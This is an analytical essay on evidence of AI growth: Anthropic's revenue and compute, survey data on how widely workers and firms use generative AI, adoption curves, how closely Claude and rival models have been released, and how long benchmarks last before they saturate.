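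Sales figures are hard to interpret when customers want more than a company can supply, because revenue then mostly reflects the company's capacity. Observer reports that Anthropic blames a shortage of computing, not of buyers, for limiting its growth. But *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, from Understanding AI, raises the possibility that growth slowed in the third quarter because demand for Claude Code and other products was nearing saturation. Thezvi thinks the main problem was that Anthropic's models had lost ground to rivals, and also mentions a possible summer lull and customers' concerns about data retention. Price cuts explain only a little of the slowdown. Anthropic estimates that they reduced revenue by about $600 million, and without them growth would have been about 52% instead of 47%.

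The next few quarters should help distinguish between these explanations. Anthropic's capacity is set to rise from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to 5 in 2026 and 9.5 in 2027, according to figures in *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO* (Parekh, 2026). If the shortage was the problem, sales should speed up as the new machines arrive. If sales stay slow, weak demand becomes the more likely cause.

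Even a real shortage of computing doesn't set a fixed limit on revenue. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic's computing costs fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% in the first half of 2026. Revenue rose about 14-fold, while computing costs rose less than fourfold. Some of that computing is used for research and training, and a company can shift those chips to serving customers or learn to serve more customers with the same chips. An executive who plans for tenfold revenue therefore needs less than ten times as much computing, but has to guess how much less.

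### More customers or heavier use

The number of customers who spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over 12 months rose from about 950 to more than 11,900 in a year, according to Financial Express. This increase may include existing customers who spent more, as well as new ones. For example, the count would rise by one if an existing customer increased its spending from $20,000 to $180,000.

Net revenue retention is more informative. It compares what a group of customers, including those who have since left, spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier. Anthropic put its figure at about 900%, so for every $100 these customers had spent, they were now spending $900. Its total revenue rose about 13-fold over 12 months. If the two figures cover comparable customers and periods, earlier customers accounted for about two-thirds of the growth and new ones for the rest. PitchBook (2026),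 an investment research firm, had conservatively estimated retention at 140% to 170% in June.

Heavier use by a company can still mean wider adoption among its staff. If a bank increases its spending ninefold, revenue alone is not enough to tell whether it has given Claude to nine times as many employees or the same programmers are running agents all night.

Revenue is also a poor guide to how many people use a product. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that 5.4% of American internet users will use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT. Yet PYMNTS reported in July that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue, though Futurum Group cautions that Anthropic's accounting makes its revenue look larger than that of some competitors. Anthropic's 11,900 largest customers spent an average of about $2.2 million each over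 12 months, while its roughly 40 million smaller customers averaged about $230.

Anthropic's revenue therefore mostly reflects the decisions of a few thousand organisations, which may be unusual. The Observer writer, who works with businesses on AI, says many of them have only a handful of agents and some basic uses that older models could already handle.

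## Use of generative AI by workers and firms

Surveys measure AI use in ordinary workplaces better than AI companies' revenue does, but their estimates differ widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of American firms used AI at the end of 2025, while about 41% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs. Much of the difference comes from whom the surveyors ask and what they count as use.

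### How many workers use it

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run the most detailed American survey of individual users of generative AI. For *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), they added questions about the technology to the Real-Time Population Survey, a regular online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. They copied the structure of the government's monthly employment survey, which began asking about computers in 1984. Their main question, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", mirrors that survey's old question about computers. They also ask about use outside work, and ask users how often and for how long they use it and how much time it saves. The Walmart Foundation paid for part of the research.

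The survey company Qualtrics recruits about 5,000 respondents for each wave from a panel of some 15 million volunteers. Respondents earn between $1.65 and $2.75 for a valid response (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2025, *Generative AI in the Labor Market*). People who take paid surveys online may be keener on technology than other people, and weighting the answers by age, education and occupation can't fully correct for that.

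The economists therefore compared their results with a survey by the Pew Research Center, which drew its sample from postal addresses and included people without internet access. In February 2024, 27% of Pew's respondents under 65 said they had ever used ChatGPT. The economists' figure for the second half of that year was 29%. ChatGPT use was growing quickly in between, so the online panel doesn't seem to exaggerate use by much.

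The latest wave is from May 2026. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) puts use in that wave at 62% of adults, and at 45% of workers for their jobs. The table compares it with August 2024. Its first two rows come from data series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes, FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. The others come from The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

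| | August 2024 (%) | May 2026 (%) | Growth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI at all | 44.6 | 61.8 | 39 |
| Workers who use it for their job | 33.3 | 45.2 | 36 |
| Workers who used it for their job last week | 28.2 | 39.2 | 39 |
| Work hours in which people use it | 4.1 | 6.3 | 54 |
| Work hours that users think it saves | 1.6 | 2.2 | 38 |

Generative AI has reached most American adults by the first measure, but by the fourth, people still do about 94% of their work without it. Hours of use grew faster than the number of users, although most of the growth in hours came from the increase in users. If users work average hours, the people who used it in a given week did so for about 16% of their working time in 2026, up from 14.5% in 2024. That increase explains only about a quarter of the growth in hours.

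The estimates of hours are rough because respondents choose from broad bands, such as "between 1 and 4 hours per day", and have to remember the previous week. Bick and colleagues' estimates for 2025 ranged from 2.0% to 8.1% of all work hours.

The polling company Gallup gets similar results from larger samples, although it asks about AI in general. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* reports that half of the 23,717 employees Gallup surveyed in February 2026 used AI in their jobs, but only 28% did so daily or weekly. In the autumn of 2025, 12% used it every day, according to Fortune (2026). In 2023, 21% of workers had used it at least occasionally.

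These surveys can establish that use is growing, but not in which quarter growth sped up. With roughly 3,500 workers in each wave of the economists' survey, chance can easily move the result by two points. Allen noted that use at work grew most in the latest quarter he had data for, which ended in November 2025. It rose by 3.4 points in that quarter, then by 2.7 and 1.8 in the next two.

Revisions can also distort estimates of growth. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) originally put use among adults in August 2024 at 39.4%, but the current series has 44.6% for the same quarter. Anyone who compares the original figure with the most recent quarter's will overstate the growth since then by about 30%.

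### What firms report

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. It originally asked whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", which excluded many office tasks, such as drafting emails. According to the think tank EIG, the share that said yes rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. In November the bureau began asking about use in any business function, and 17.3% said yes.

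The new wording probably accounts for about six of the seven points in that jump. Allen reports that the share grew by 68% in the year to September, and two more months at that pace would have raised it from 10% to about 11%. A chart that joined the two series would wrongly show a sharp acceleration in late 2025.

Since the change, growth has been modest. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of firms using AI at 17% to 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share was 37%. The overall share is lower because it counts all firms equally and small firms are far more numerous. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses the same survey, finds that the 18% of firms using AI accounted for 32% of employment.

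Even this weighted figure is below the 41% of workers who say they use generative AI, although it counts everyone at a firm that uses AI, including people who don't use it themselves. So at least roughly 9% of workers must be using generative AI at a firm that reports no AI use, or for an employer that a business survey leaves out, such as a state school. Bick and colleagues suspect that firm surveys miss tools that employees bring in themselves. They quote the founder of a cloud storage company, who remembers office workers in the early 2010s signing up for his service without involving their IT departments.

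Surveys of workers find higher AI use in the United States than in Europe, whereas surveys of firms find the reverse (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*). A companion paper, *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), traces an important part of the gaps to differences in the make-up of the workforce and of firms. AI use is also closely related to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage it.

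Eurostat, the EU's statistical office and the best source on individual use in Europe, found that 32.7% of EU residents aged 16 to 74 used generative AI in 2025 (cited in Watanabe, 2026, *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*). The American figure for the third quarter of that year was 54.5%, but the true difference is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because Eurostat includes people up to ten years older and counts only use within the previous three months. Bengio and colleagues think adoption is lower still in poorer countries, probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

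### When the clock starts

Bick and colleagues compare generative AI with earlier technologies by counting the years since each one's first mass-market product. They start with the IBM PC in August 1981 for computers, the opening to commercial traffic in April 1995 for the internet, and ChatGPT in November 2022 for generative AI. They originally estimated that nearly 40% of adults used generative AI after two years. The St. Louis Fed says the internet took about five years to reach a similar level, and PCs about twelve.

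Generative AI's lead over the computer is much smaller at work, where about 27% of workers used generative AI after two years and 25% used a computer after three. Nearly all of the lead comes from use outside work, where 34% of adults used generative AI in 2024 but only 5% used a computer at home in 1984. A home computer was expensive, while ChatGPT is free to anyone with a phone or laptop.

The result also depends on the starting dates, which the economists based partly on ChatGPT's answers. The PC's start could be moved back to 1977, when three popular home computers, including the Apple II, went on sale, and generative AI's to 2020, when OpenAI first offered developers access to GPT-3. The table shows how the choice of dates affects the comparison of use at work. The PC figures are upper limits, because the government didn't ask about computers until 1984.

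| AI clock starts with | PC clock starts with | Years until about a quarter of workers used AI | Years until a quarter used computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2022 | IBM PC, 1981 | 2 | 3 |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Apple II, 1977 | 2 | 7 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | IBM PC, 1981 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Apple II, 1977 | 4 | 7 |

AI adoption looks slower than PC adoption only if AI is counted from GPT-3, a tool for programmers, and the PC from the IBM PC, a finished mass-market product. That comparison seems unfair. AI is ahead by one year if ChatGPT is matched with the IBM PC, and by three years if GPT-3 is matched with the Apple II.

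A one-year lead is small enough that a revision can change the comparison. In their February 2025 working paper, Bick and colleagues described adoption at work as being as fast as the PC's. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, as published in *Management Science* in 2026, describes it as faster. Between the two versions, their estimate of the share of workers who had used generative AI in the previous week rose from 23% to 27%.

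None of these comparisons cover hours of use, because the 1984 question was only whether people used a computer. A bookkeeper with a new PC may well have used it all day. In 2024, about two-thirds of people who used generative AI for work did so for less than an hour on the days they used it. PC use might easily exceed generative AI use if both were measured in hours.

Watanabe, who works for the software company Glasp, avoids the problem of starting dates by comparing the technologies at equal levels of use. For each of 16 European countries, he finds the year when internet use was closest to generative AI use in 2025. These years range from 2003 to 2010. In Greece, for example, 44% of people used generative AI in 2025, about as many as used the internet in 2010. Counting from 1995, the internet took fifteen years to reach that level, while generative AI took three.

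But Greece adopted the internet late. In Germany, France, the Netherlands and most of the other countries that Watanabe couldn't match, internet use was already higher in the earliest data he could use than AI use is today. The comparison based on the 16 countries therefore overstates AI's advantage over the internet in Europe as a whole.

### Why early figures do not reveal the ceiling

Fast growth in the first few years is poor evidence of how far a technology will eventually spread. Adoption often roughly follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and has the formula

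share in year *t* = *K* / (1 + *A* × e^(−*rt*)).

*K* is the ceiling, the share that the curve approaches in the long run. *A* determines where the curve starts, and *r* determines how quickly it climbs. While the share is far below the ceiling, the 1 in the denominator has little effect, and the formula is close to (*K*/*A*) × e^(*rt*), which is ordinary exponential growth. Early data can then be used to estimate *r* and the ratio of *K* to *A*, but not *K* itself.

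Suppose 4% of firms use a technology in year 0 and 10% in year 2. A curve with a ceiling of 30% passes through both points if *A* is 6.5 and *r* is 0.59, and a curve with a ceiling of 90% also does if *A* is 21.5 and *r* is 0.49.

| Year | Share with a 30% ceiling (%) | Share with a 90% ceiling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 14.2 | 15.3 |
| 4 | 18.6 | 22.6 |
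| 6 | 25.2 | 42.7 |
| 10 | 29.5 | 78.0 |

In year 1 the curves differ by about 0.1 percentage points, with the lower-ceiling technology slightly ahead. In year 3 the difference would be barely detectable in a survey of 5,000. By year 10 one technology is in nearly 30% of firms and the other is in 78%. An insider who saw only the first three years of sales could not tell which technology they came from.

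A logistic curve gains the most percentage points per year when it is halfway to its ceiling, so the ceiling becomes easier to estimate once growth slows. Growth in American adults' use of generative AI hasn't slowed yet. Use rose by 7.2 points between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, and by the same amount over the same months a year later. With a ceiling of 70%, the second rise should have been about a third smaller than the first. Each rise could be off by two points through chance, so their being equal is only mild evidence that the ceiling is well above 70%.

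Hours of use could have a much lower ceiling than the number of users. In the survey data that Equitable Growth describes, nobody reported using AI to drive trucks or collect specimens from patients, and many jobs consist mainly of such tasks. The formula also assumes that the ceiling stays fixed, but a better AI model can raise it.

### What firms expected

Firms are fairly good at forecasting their own use of AI a few months ahead. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use it within six months, and actual use reached that level by the end of June, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The following winter, 18% used it and 22% expected to be using it within six months. By early May the share using it was still no higher than 20%, so the second forecast was probably slightly too high or a little early.

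Executives did much worse when they forecast what AI would do for their business. In IBM's 2024 survey of chief executives, 49% expected to be using generative AI mainly to drive growth by 2026. In its 2026 survey, only 10% said they were. The respondents may not have been the same people, but a change in the sample is unlikely to explain such a large difference. IBM sells AI software and consulting, so it had little reason to publicise a disappointing answer, which makes the 2026 result more believable.

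The six-month plans may have proved accurate when the growth expectations did not because a chief executive controls whether a company buys AI, but not whether it brings in new customers. The growth forecast also covered two years and was made when few companies had much experience with the technology.

A larger survey suggests that the benefits have been slow to arrive elsewhere too. Economists at central banks and universities surveyed about 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and the National Bureau of Economic Research published the results in 2026. About 70% of the firms used AI, far more than in the Census Bureau's data, presumably because the samples and the wording differ. More than 80% said AI had not affected their employment or productivity over the previous three years, but the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next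 three. IBM's survey results are a reason to be sceptical of that forecast, though it is much more modest than the expectations in IBM's surveys.

### Whether institutions slow it down

Narayanan and Kapoor would have expected this delay, because they argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that better models do little to speed up the slowest parts of adoption. A hospital that wants software to help with diagnosis has to decide who checks its output, who is liable for its mistakes and how doctors' work should change, and these decisions take time however capable the model is. The more harm a mistake can do, the more evidence regulators and managers will demand before they rely on the software. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They also reject the comparison with PCs because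 it doesn't account for hours of use or the price of a computer.

The usual reply is that generative AI avoids much of the delay that followed the electrification of factories. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that it spreads quickly because it runs on existing digital infrastructure and people can use it without special training. Competition could shorten the delay further, since a law firm that takes ten years to reorganise may lose its clients to one that takes three. Appel and colleagues work for Anthropic, which profits from adoption, but they also expect firms to need time to restructure, and they think some will first have to spend heavily on organising their data.

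Data on individual occupations mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor where records are sensitive or errors can have serious consequences. Based on one score of how much of an occupation's work AI could in principle help with, 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would be expected to use AI, but Equitable Growth reports that only 16.8% do. Use is also lower than predicted for prescribing treatments and for checking that documents comply with rules. Limits on what AI can do can't easily explain these gaps, because the scores already account for them.

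Some workers use AI much more than the scores predict, including special education teachers (70.9%) and people who repair computers and office machines (75.7%). Both jobs involve a lot of work with people or objects, but also planning and looking things up. Workers who can decide for themselves how to do their jobs often seem to find uses that the researchers hadn't thought of. This fits the idea that institutions are the main brake, because use runs ahead of the forecasts where nobody has to approve it. (The survey covers nearly 14,000 workers spread over many occupations, so some of these percentages must rest on few people.)

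Firms that don't use AI give a wider range of reasons. In the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*, which covers businesses in the central United States, they mention a lack of skills, data or infrastructure, or no business need. The first three delay adoption in the way that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. But a firm with no need for AI may never adopt it, which would limit how widely AI is eventually used rather than how quickly it spreads. Most of the surveyed firms that use AI say their use is experimental or limited.

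Chatbots spread quickly in the Danish workplaces studied by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, without much changing how firms paid or deployed their staff. The study's abstract, reproduced in the University of Rochester's *AI Use in the Workplace*, reports that most employers encouraged the use of chatbots and many had built their own. Workers saved about 3% of their time on average, but the researchers found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation and could rule out effects larger than 1%.

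The reply is right about the first step. Cheap access on devices people already owned is probably the main reason why 62% of American adults use generative AI three and a half years after ChatGPT came out. It may also have made use less unequal. Watanabe finds that the typical gap in use between people with high and low levels of education was 29 percentage points for generative AI in 2025, compared with 56 for the internet when a similar share of people used it. This result is less certain when he measures the gap as a ratio. So far, there is much less evidence that competition is forcing firms to reorganise quickly.

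If the share of work hours in which Americans use generative AI keeps growing as it has since 2024, it will double about every 2.8 years and reach 25% around the beginning of 2032. This projection extrapolates from less than two years of data, and if growth follows a logistic curve, its ceiling is uncertain. Use may deepen as workers gain experience. Equitable Growth reports that people who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do, and that millions of workers have yet to reach that point.

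## Gaps between model releases and lifetimes of benchmarks

Michael Gerstenhaber of Anthropic has claimed that the gap between Claude releases shrank from six months to two and would keep shrinking. Release dates are easy to look up, which makes them popular evidence that AI milestones are arriving faster. In the interview *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*, Mann argues that AI progress has been accelerating, not plateauing, and cites the cadence of model releases, which "used to be once a year".

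But a company decides when to release a model and what to call it, so the gaps between releases can shrink because research is going faster or because the company has changed how it schedules or names releases. A similar problem affects another popular sign of acceleration, how quickly models reach near-top scores on new benchmarks.

### The Claude releases

Anthropic's release dates don't quite fit Gerstenhaber's numbers. In Epoch AI's list of models, the gaps between the main releases from Claude 3 to Claude 4 are 112, 124, 125 and 87 days, so the first three were roughly four months and the last was roughly three. (Epoch AI dates Claude 3 to 29 February 2024, but Fortune (2024) puts the launch in March, so the first gap was probably a few days shorter.) The first gap of under two months ended in September 2025. The gaps did shrink, as Gerstenhaber said, but they started out shorter than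 he claimed.

The table below lists each Claude model that scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) than all earlier Claude models. This leaves out small, cheap models. The scores and dates come from a later Epoch AI table.

| Model | Release | Days since previous entry | ECI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | | 130.0 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | 124 | 134.3 | 4.3 |
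| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 125 | 141.8 | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 87 | 143.1 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 75 | 144.3 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 55 | 146.9 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 56 | 149.6 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 73 | 155.6 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 70 | 156.3 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 42 | 158.3 | 2.0 |
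| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 12 | 161.0 | 2.7 |

The average gap between releases was about 125 days up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 59 days after it. Scores did not rise any faster, growing by about 17 points a year in the first period and 15 in the second. If halving the gaps had doubled the pace of improvement, the second figure should have been well above 30. The drop from 17 to 15 is weak evidence that Anthropic slowed down, because each score is uncertain by several points and the first period ends with a large jump to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which SiliconANGLE (2025) describes as Anthropic's first reasoning model.

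Others saw a slowdown in the same releases. On a panel transcribed in Learning Library, the host noted that Claude 3.5 came about three months after Claude 3, but Claude 4 took another year. He thought big new generations were slowing down across the industry. When asked when Claude 5 would arrive, one panellist guessed "a few months" and another guessed a year or a bit more. Claude Fable 5 came out about a year after Claude 4, close to the second guess.

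The host was counting changes in the version number, while Gerstenhaber's figure of two months only makes sense if smaller updates count too. Both methods are valid, but anyone forecasting "the next Claude" needs to specify which one they are using.

Lists of releases also omit models that never came out. Anthropic planned to release Claude Opus 3.5 in 2024, but in The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*, Amodei would say only that it would arrive "at some point". The next Opus in Epoch AI's table is Opus 4, nearly fifteen months after Opus 3, so anyone following only Anthropic's largest models would have seen a long gap during the supposed acceleration. Amodei also pointed out that the much smaller Haiku 3.5 already matched Opus 3, so the missing model did not mean that research had stopped.

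### More companies, more sizes and smaller steps

If four companies each release a model every 120 days, evenly spaced, a new model appears every 30 days. With eight such companies, one appears every 15 days, although no company has sped up. Fortune (2025) remarked in May that a new model seemed to come out every other week, the sort of impression a crowded market produces.

In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) tried to separate the two effects by counting 67 flagship releases from seven companies between March 2023 and July 2026. The figures are average gaps between releases, in days.

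| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to mid-July |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven companies | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| Anthropic | 116 | 55 | 29 |
| OpenAI | 103 | 52 | 35 |

Segreto calls the shrinking gap across the industry largely a composition effect, but these numbers suggest that this is only about half the explanation. Converted into yearly rates, they imply that the seven companies together went from about 13 releases a year in 2024 to 46 in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic went from about 7 to 23, accounting for roughly half of the increase. The other half came from companies that started releasing models or released them more often.

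A count that leaves out minor updates gives much lower release rates. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) finds six major releases from Anthropic and five from OpenAI in the year to June 2026. It still finds that Anthropic's rate roughly tripled and OpenAI's more than doubled, while DeepSeek's stayed steady.

The two counts differ on Google: SwiftAlerts finds that it released models in quick succession in the second quarter of 2026, whereas Segreto finds that its average gap widened that year. Both say that Meta has released no frontier model since Llama 4 in April 2025, but Epoch AI's table includes Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, with a score close to that of the best Google model then available. Missing one model matters a lot when a company has made only a handful of releases, so these counts are more reliable for the two companies with the most releases than for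 the rest.

SwiftAlerts tests a suggestion by the business professor Ethan Mollick that companies whose AI helps to improve itself should release products faster. It concludes that the release dates fit this idea, but that more money, better management or a decision to ship more often could also explain them.

In StationLM's *How Anthropic’s product team moves faster than anyone else*, Cat Wu, head of product for Claude Code, says she wants to remove "every single barrier to shipping things" and that many product features that used to take six months now take much less time. A team can launch features without training a new model, but the same attitude would also make a company quicker to release a model it has already trained.

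Launching the sizes of a model family separately adds more release dates. In Epoch AI's tables, the three sizes of Claude 3 appear within about a week of each other. Anthropic spread the three sizes of Claude 4.5 over eight weeks, with Sonnet in September 2025, Haiku in October and Opus in November. Segreto counts models launched on the same day as one release, so a company that launches three sizes on different days can triple its count without training any more models.

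Smaller version steps have a similar effect. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so the gap between whole-number versions shrank only from nearly 34 months to 29. Then GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 all appeared within nine months of GPT-5. A company whose models improve by 12 ECI points a year can release one model that is 12 points better or six that are each two points better than the last. Customers benefit from getting improvements sooner with six releases, but after a year they have an equally good model either way.

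Segreto thinks companies can make this switch only once, and that further halving would need a new cause, such as faster training or automated research. That is a good reason to doubt the second part of Gerstenhaber's claim. A gap of two months can halve only about six times before it reaches one day. Segreto nevertheless extrapolates the trends, and projects that Anthropic will release a model every day by around 2031 and OpenAI by around 2033. Google would reach daily releases in 2029 if its fastest year is typical, and never if its latest year is. This wide range suggests that a few years of release dates are a poor basis for forecasting.

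### Records on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Counting only models that beat every earlier model from any company removes most of the minor releases. By this measure, GPT-4's score of 125.8 remained the record until February 2024. Seven records in 2024 then raised the highest ECI score by 16.9 points, to 142.7 for OpenAI's o1, and nine in 2025 raised it by another 12.0, to 154.7 for GPT-5.2 Pro. Records came more often in 2025, but the average gain per record fell from 2.4 points to 1.3.

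The larger number of records in 2025 is not robust. Some of them come from companies launching two models on the same day, such as o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. If a weaker model and a stronger one appear together, both can count as records. The scores also change when Epoch AI refits the index. The table below compares the current scores with those in an earlier edition, which has data to December 2025.

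| Scores and counting method | Records in 2024 | Points per record | Records in 2025 | Points per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current, every model | 7 | 2.4 | 9 | 1.3 |
| Current, one record per day | 6 | 2.8 | 7 | 1.7 |
| Earlier, every model | 7 | 2.4 | 7 | 1.7 |
| Earlier, one record per day | 6 | 2.7 | 6 | 2.0 |

Records were smaller in 2025 than in 2024 in all four rows. They were more frequent only with the current scores, and by only one if same-day launches count once. With the earlier edition's scores, records came no faster in 2025.

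Smaller records don't mean slower growth. The 16.9-point gain was between models released 21 months apart, because no model beat GPT-4 in the rest of 2023, while the next 12.0 points took slightly less than a year. Growth was therefore roughly 10 points a year and then 12, and Epoch AI estimates a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. The average size of a record is the total gain divided by the number of records, so it shrinks whenever companies split the same progress into more releases.

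Some records were also set by margins too small to mean much. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by about half a point and GPT-5.2 beat Google's Gemini 3 Pro by 0.3 points, while the uncertainty ranges are around nine points wide. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 fell 0.3 points short of GPT-5.5 Pro. A tiny revision to the scores would give Claude Fable 5 the record and cut GPT-5.5 Pro's time at the top to 47 days.

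GPT-4 held first place for 352 days. Epoch AI counts 17 later leaders up to June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. Most of this shortening happened at once, when GPT-4 lost its lead. The longest leads since then lasted 98, 96 and 84 days, all for models released in 2024. The next longest, 61 and 58 days, were for models released in 2025. Epoch AI treats any increase in the top score as a change of leader, and says several leads would be moderately longer if it required a statistically significant difference.

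The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests that competition has become much fiercer and that the jumps between leaders have become faster but smaller. Competition can shorten the time a model leads even if the best score grows at a constant rate. When one company is far ahead, its model stays in first place until the company replaces it or rivals catch up. When several companies are almost level, the one with the newest model is often in front.

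### How long benchmarks last

A benchmark's lifetime runs from its launch until saturation, when it no longer separates the best models. Older studies often use a slightly different end point, when a model first matches an estimate of human performance. In *Dynabench* (2021), Douwe Kiela and colleagues observed that models used to take decades to match human performance but by then routinely did so within a few years.

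MNIST, a set of handwritten digits released in 1998, lasted well over a decade by this measure. The annual ImageNet contest, in which software had to identify objects in photographs, began in 2010, and models beat an estimate of human accuracy in 2015. GLUE, a set of nine tests of language understanding, appeared in 2018 and lasted about a year. A harder successor, SuperGLUE, soon followed and lasted less than two years.

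Benchmarks therefore had short lives more than three years before ChatGPT came out, so its launch can't have started the pattern.

It's also hard to tell how much of the drop in lifetime from MNIST to GLUE came from faster progress. In 1998 there were far fewer researchers, and they had far less computing power. GLUE also appeared only six months before Google introduced BERT, a language model trained first on large amounts of ordinary text and then on the test tasks. BERT raised the best GLUE score by nearly eight points. A benchmark released just before a breakthrough will have a short life even if breakthroughs are no more common than they used to be.

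Reasoning models may have raised scores on some newer tests as BERT did on older ones. OpenAI launched SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, in August 2024, just before its first reasoning models. GPT-4o solved 33%. Fifteen months later, Anthropic reported 81% for Claude Opus 4.5. In March 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that ordinary people can solve. The leading models scored in the low single digits, but by December GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 54%.

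Some of the gains on SWE-bench Verified come from better harnesses rather than better models. A harness is the software a model needs to open files, run code and try again. When OpenAI introduced the benchmark, it pointed out that GPT-4's score on a smaller set of similar problems ranged from under 3% to 28% depending on the harness. If a developer improves the harness and the model together, a chart of scores over time shows both improvements as if they came from the model.

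### What makes a lifetime misleading

Designers decide how hard a benchmark is, which partly determines how long it will last. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions published in January 2025, discarded questions that leading models could already answer. This is largely why the best models scored below 10% at launch. The low scores showed that there were expert questions the models couldn't answer, but not that the models were bad at expert questions in general.

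The method that Ho and colleagues use for the ECI makes it possible to estimate how much the choice of difficulty matters. A model's expected score on a test is

1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *s* is how sharply the score responds to the difference. Suppose a gain of 8 ECI points raises a model's score from 10% to 50%, and another 8 points raises it from 50% to 90%. If the best models gain 14 points a year, a test on which they start at 10% will take about 14 months to reach 90%. The table gives the result for other starting scores, and for a test on which each of those steps takes only 4 points.

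| Best score at launch | Months to 90% if each step takes 8 points | Months to 90% if each step takes 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21 | 11 |
| 10% | 14 | 7 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |

The lifetimes in this table range from 3 to 21 months, although the models improve at the same rate throughout. The shorter lifetimes in the last column are for tests whose questions are all about equally hard. A model that can answer one of those questions can soon answer nearly all of them, so scores can jump from 1% to 90% in under a year even when progress is steady. Lifetimes are evidence of acceleration only if the tests started at similar scores and had a similar spread of difficulty.

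Training models for a particular benchmark can shorten its lifetime further. Developers know which benchmarks customers and journalists care about, and can train their models on similar problems. OpenAI trained the version of o3 that it presented in December 2024 on 75% of the public training puzzles for ARC-AGI-1, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2. The organisers had published those puzzles for training, so using them wasn't cheating. But such training may improve a model's score more than its ability to solve unfamiliar puzzles.

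Leaked problems have the same effect. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from public software projects, so a model may have seen both the bug and its fix during training. Keeping tasks secret reduces this risk but makes it harder for outsiders to check them for mistakes.

Faulty problems usually make a benchmark last longer, because even a perfect model can't get full marks. OpenAI tried to fix this in SWE-bench by creating SWE-bench Verified. It paid programmers to check a sample of the original problems and discarded 68% of them, mostly because the description was too vague or the test could reject a correct solution. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that the literature contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam. If 29% of a test's answer key is wrong, models stuck at 71% might have already mastered the test.

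Saturation also makes it hard to compare progress across periods. Epoch AI compared the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with that from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and found dramatic gains both times. But it used the benchmarks that mattered in each period, and concedes that no single objective measure covers long-term progress. Segreto raises the same objection to comparing scores across years. A model at 90% can gain at most 10 more points, and by then researchers have usually moved on to a harder test.

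Benchmarks that models have not yet saturated tend to attract less attention than those they have. Epoch AI added 22 benchmarks to its tracking in about two months in 2026, and few people outside the field will hear of most of them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes two recent tests that were still far from saturated in July. In EBR-bench, models repeatedly play a complex board game, and Epoch AI found little evidence that they learned from experience. MirrorCode asks models to rebuild entire programs from scratch, sometimes over weeks, and the best model scored 56%.

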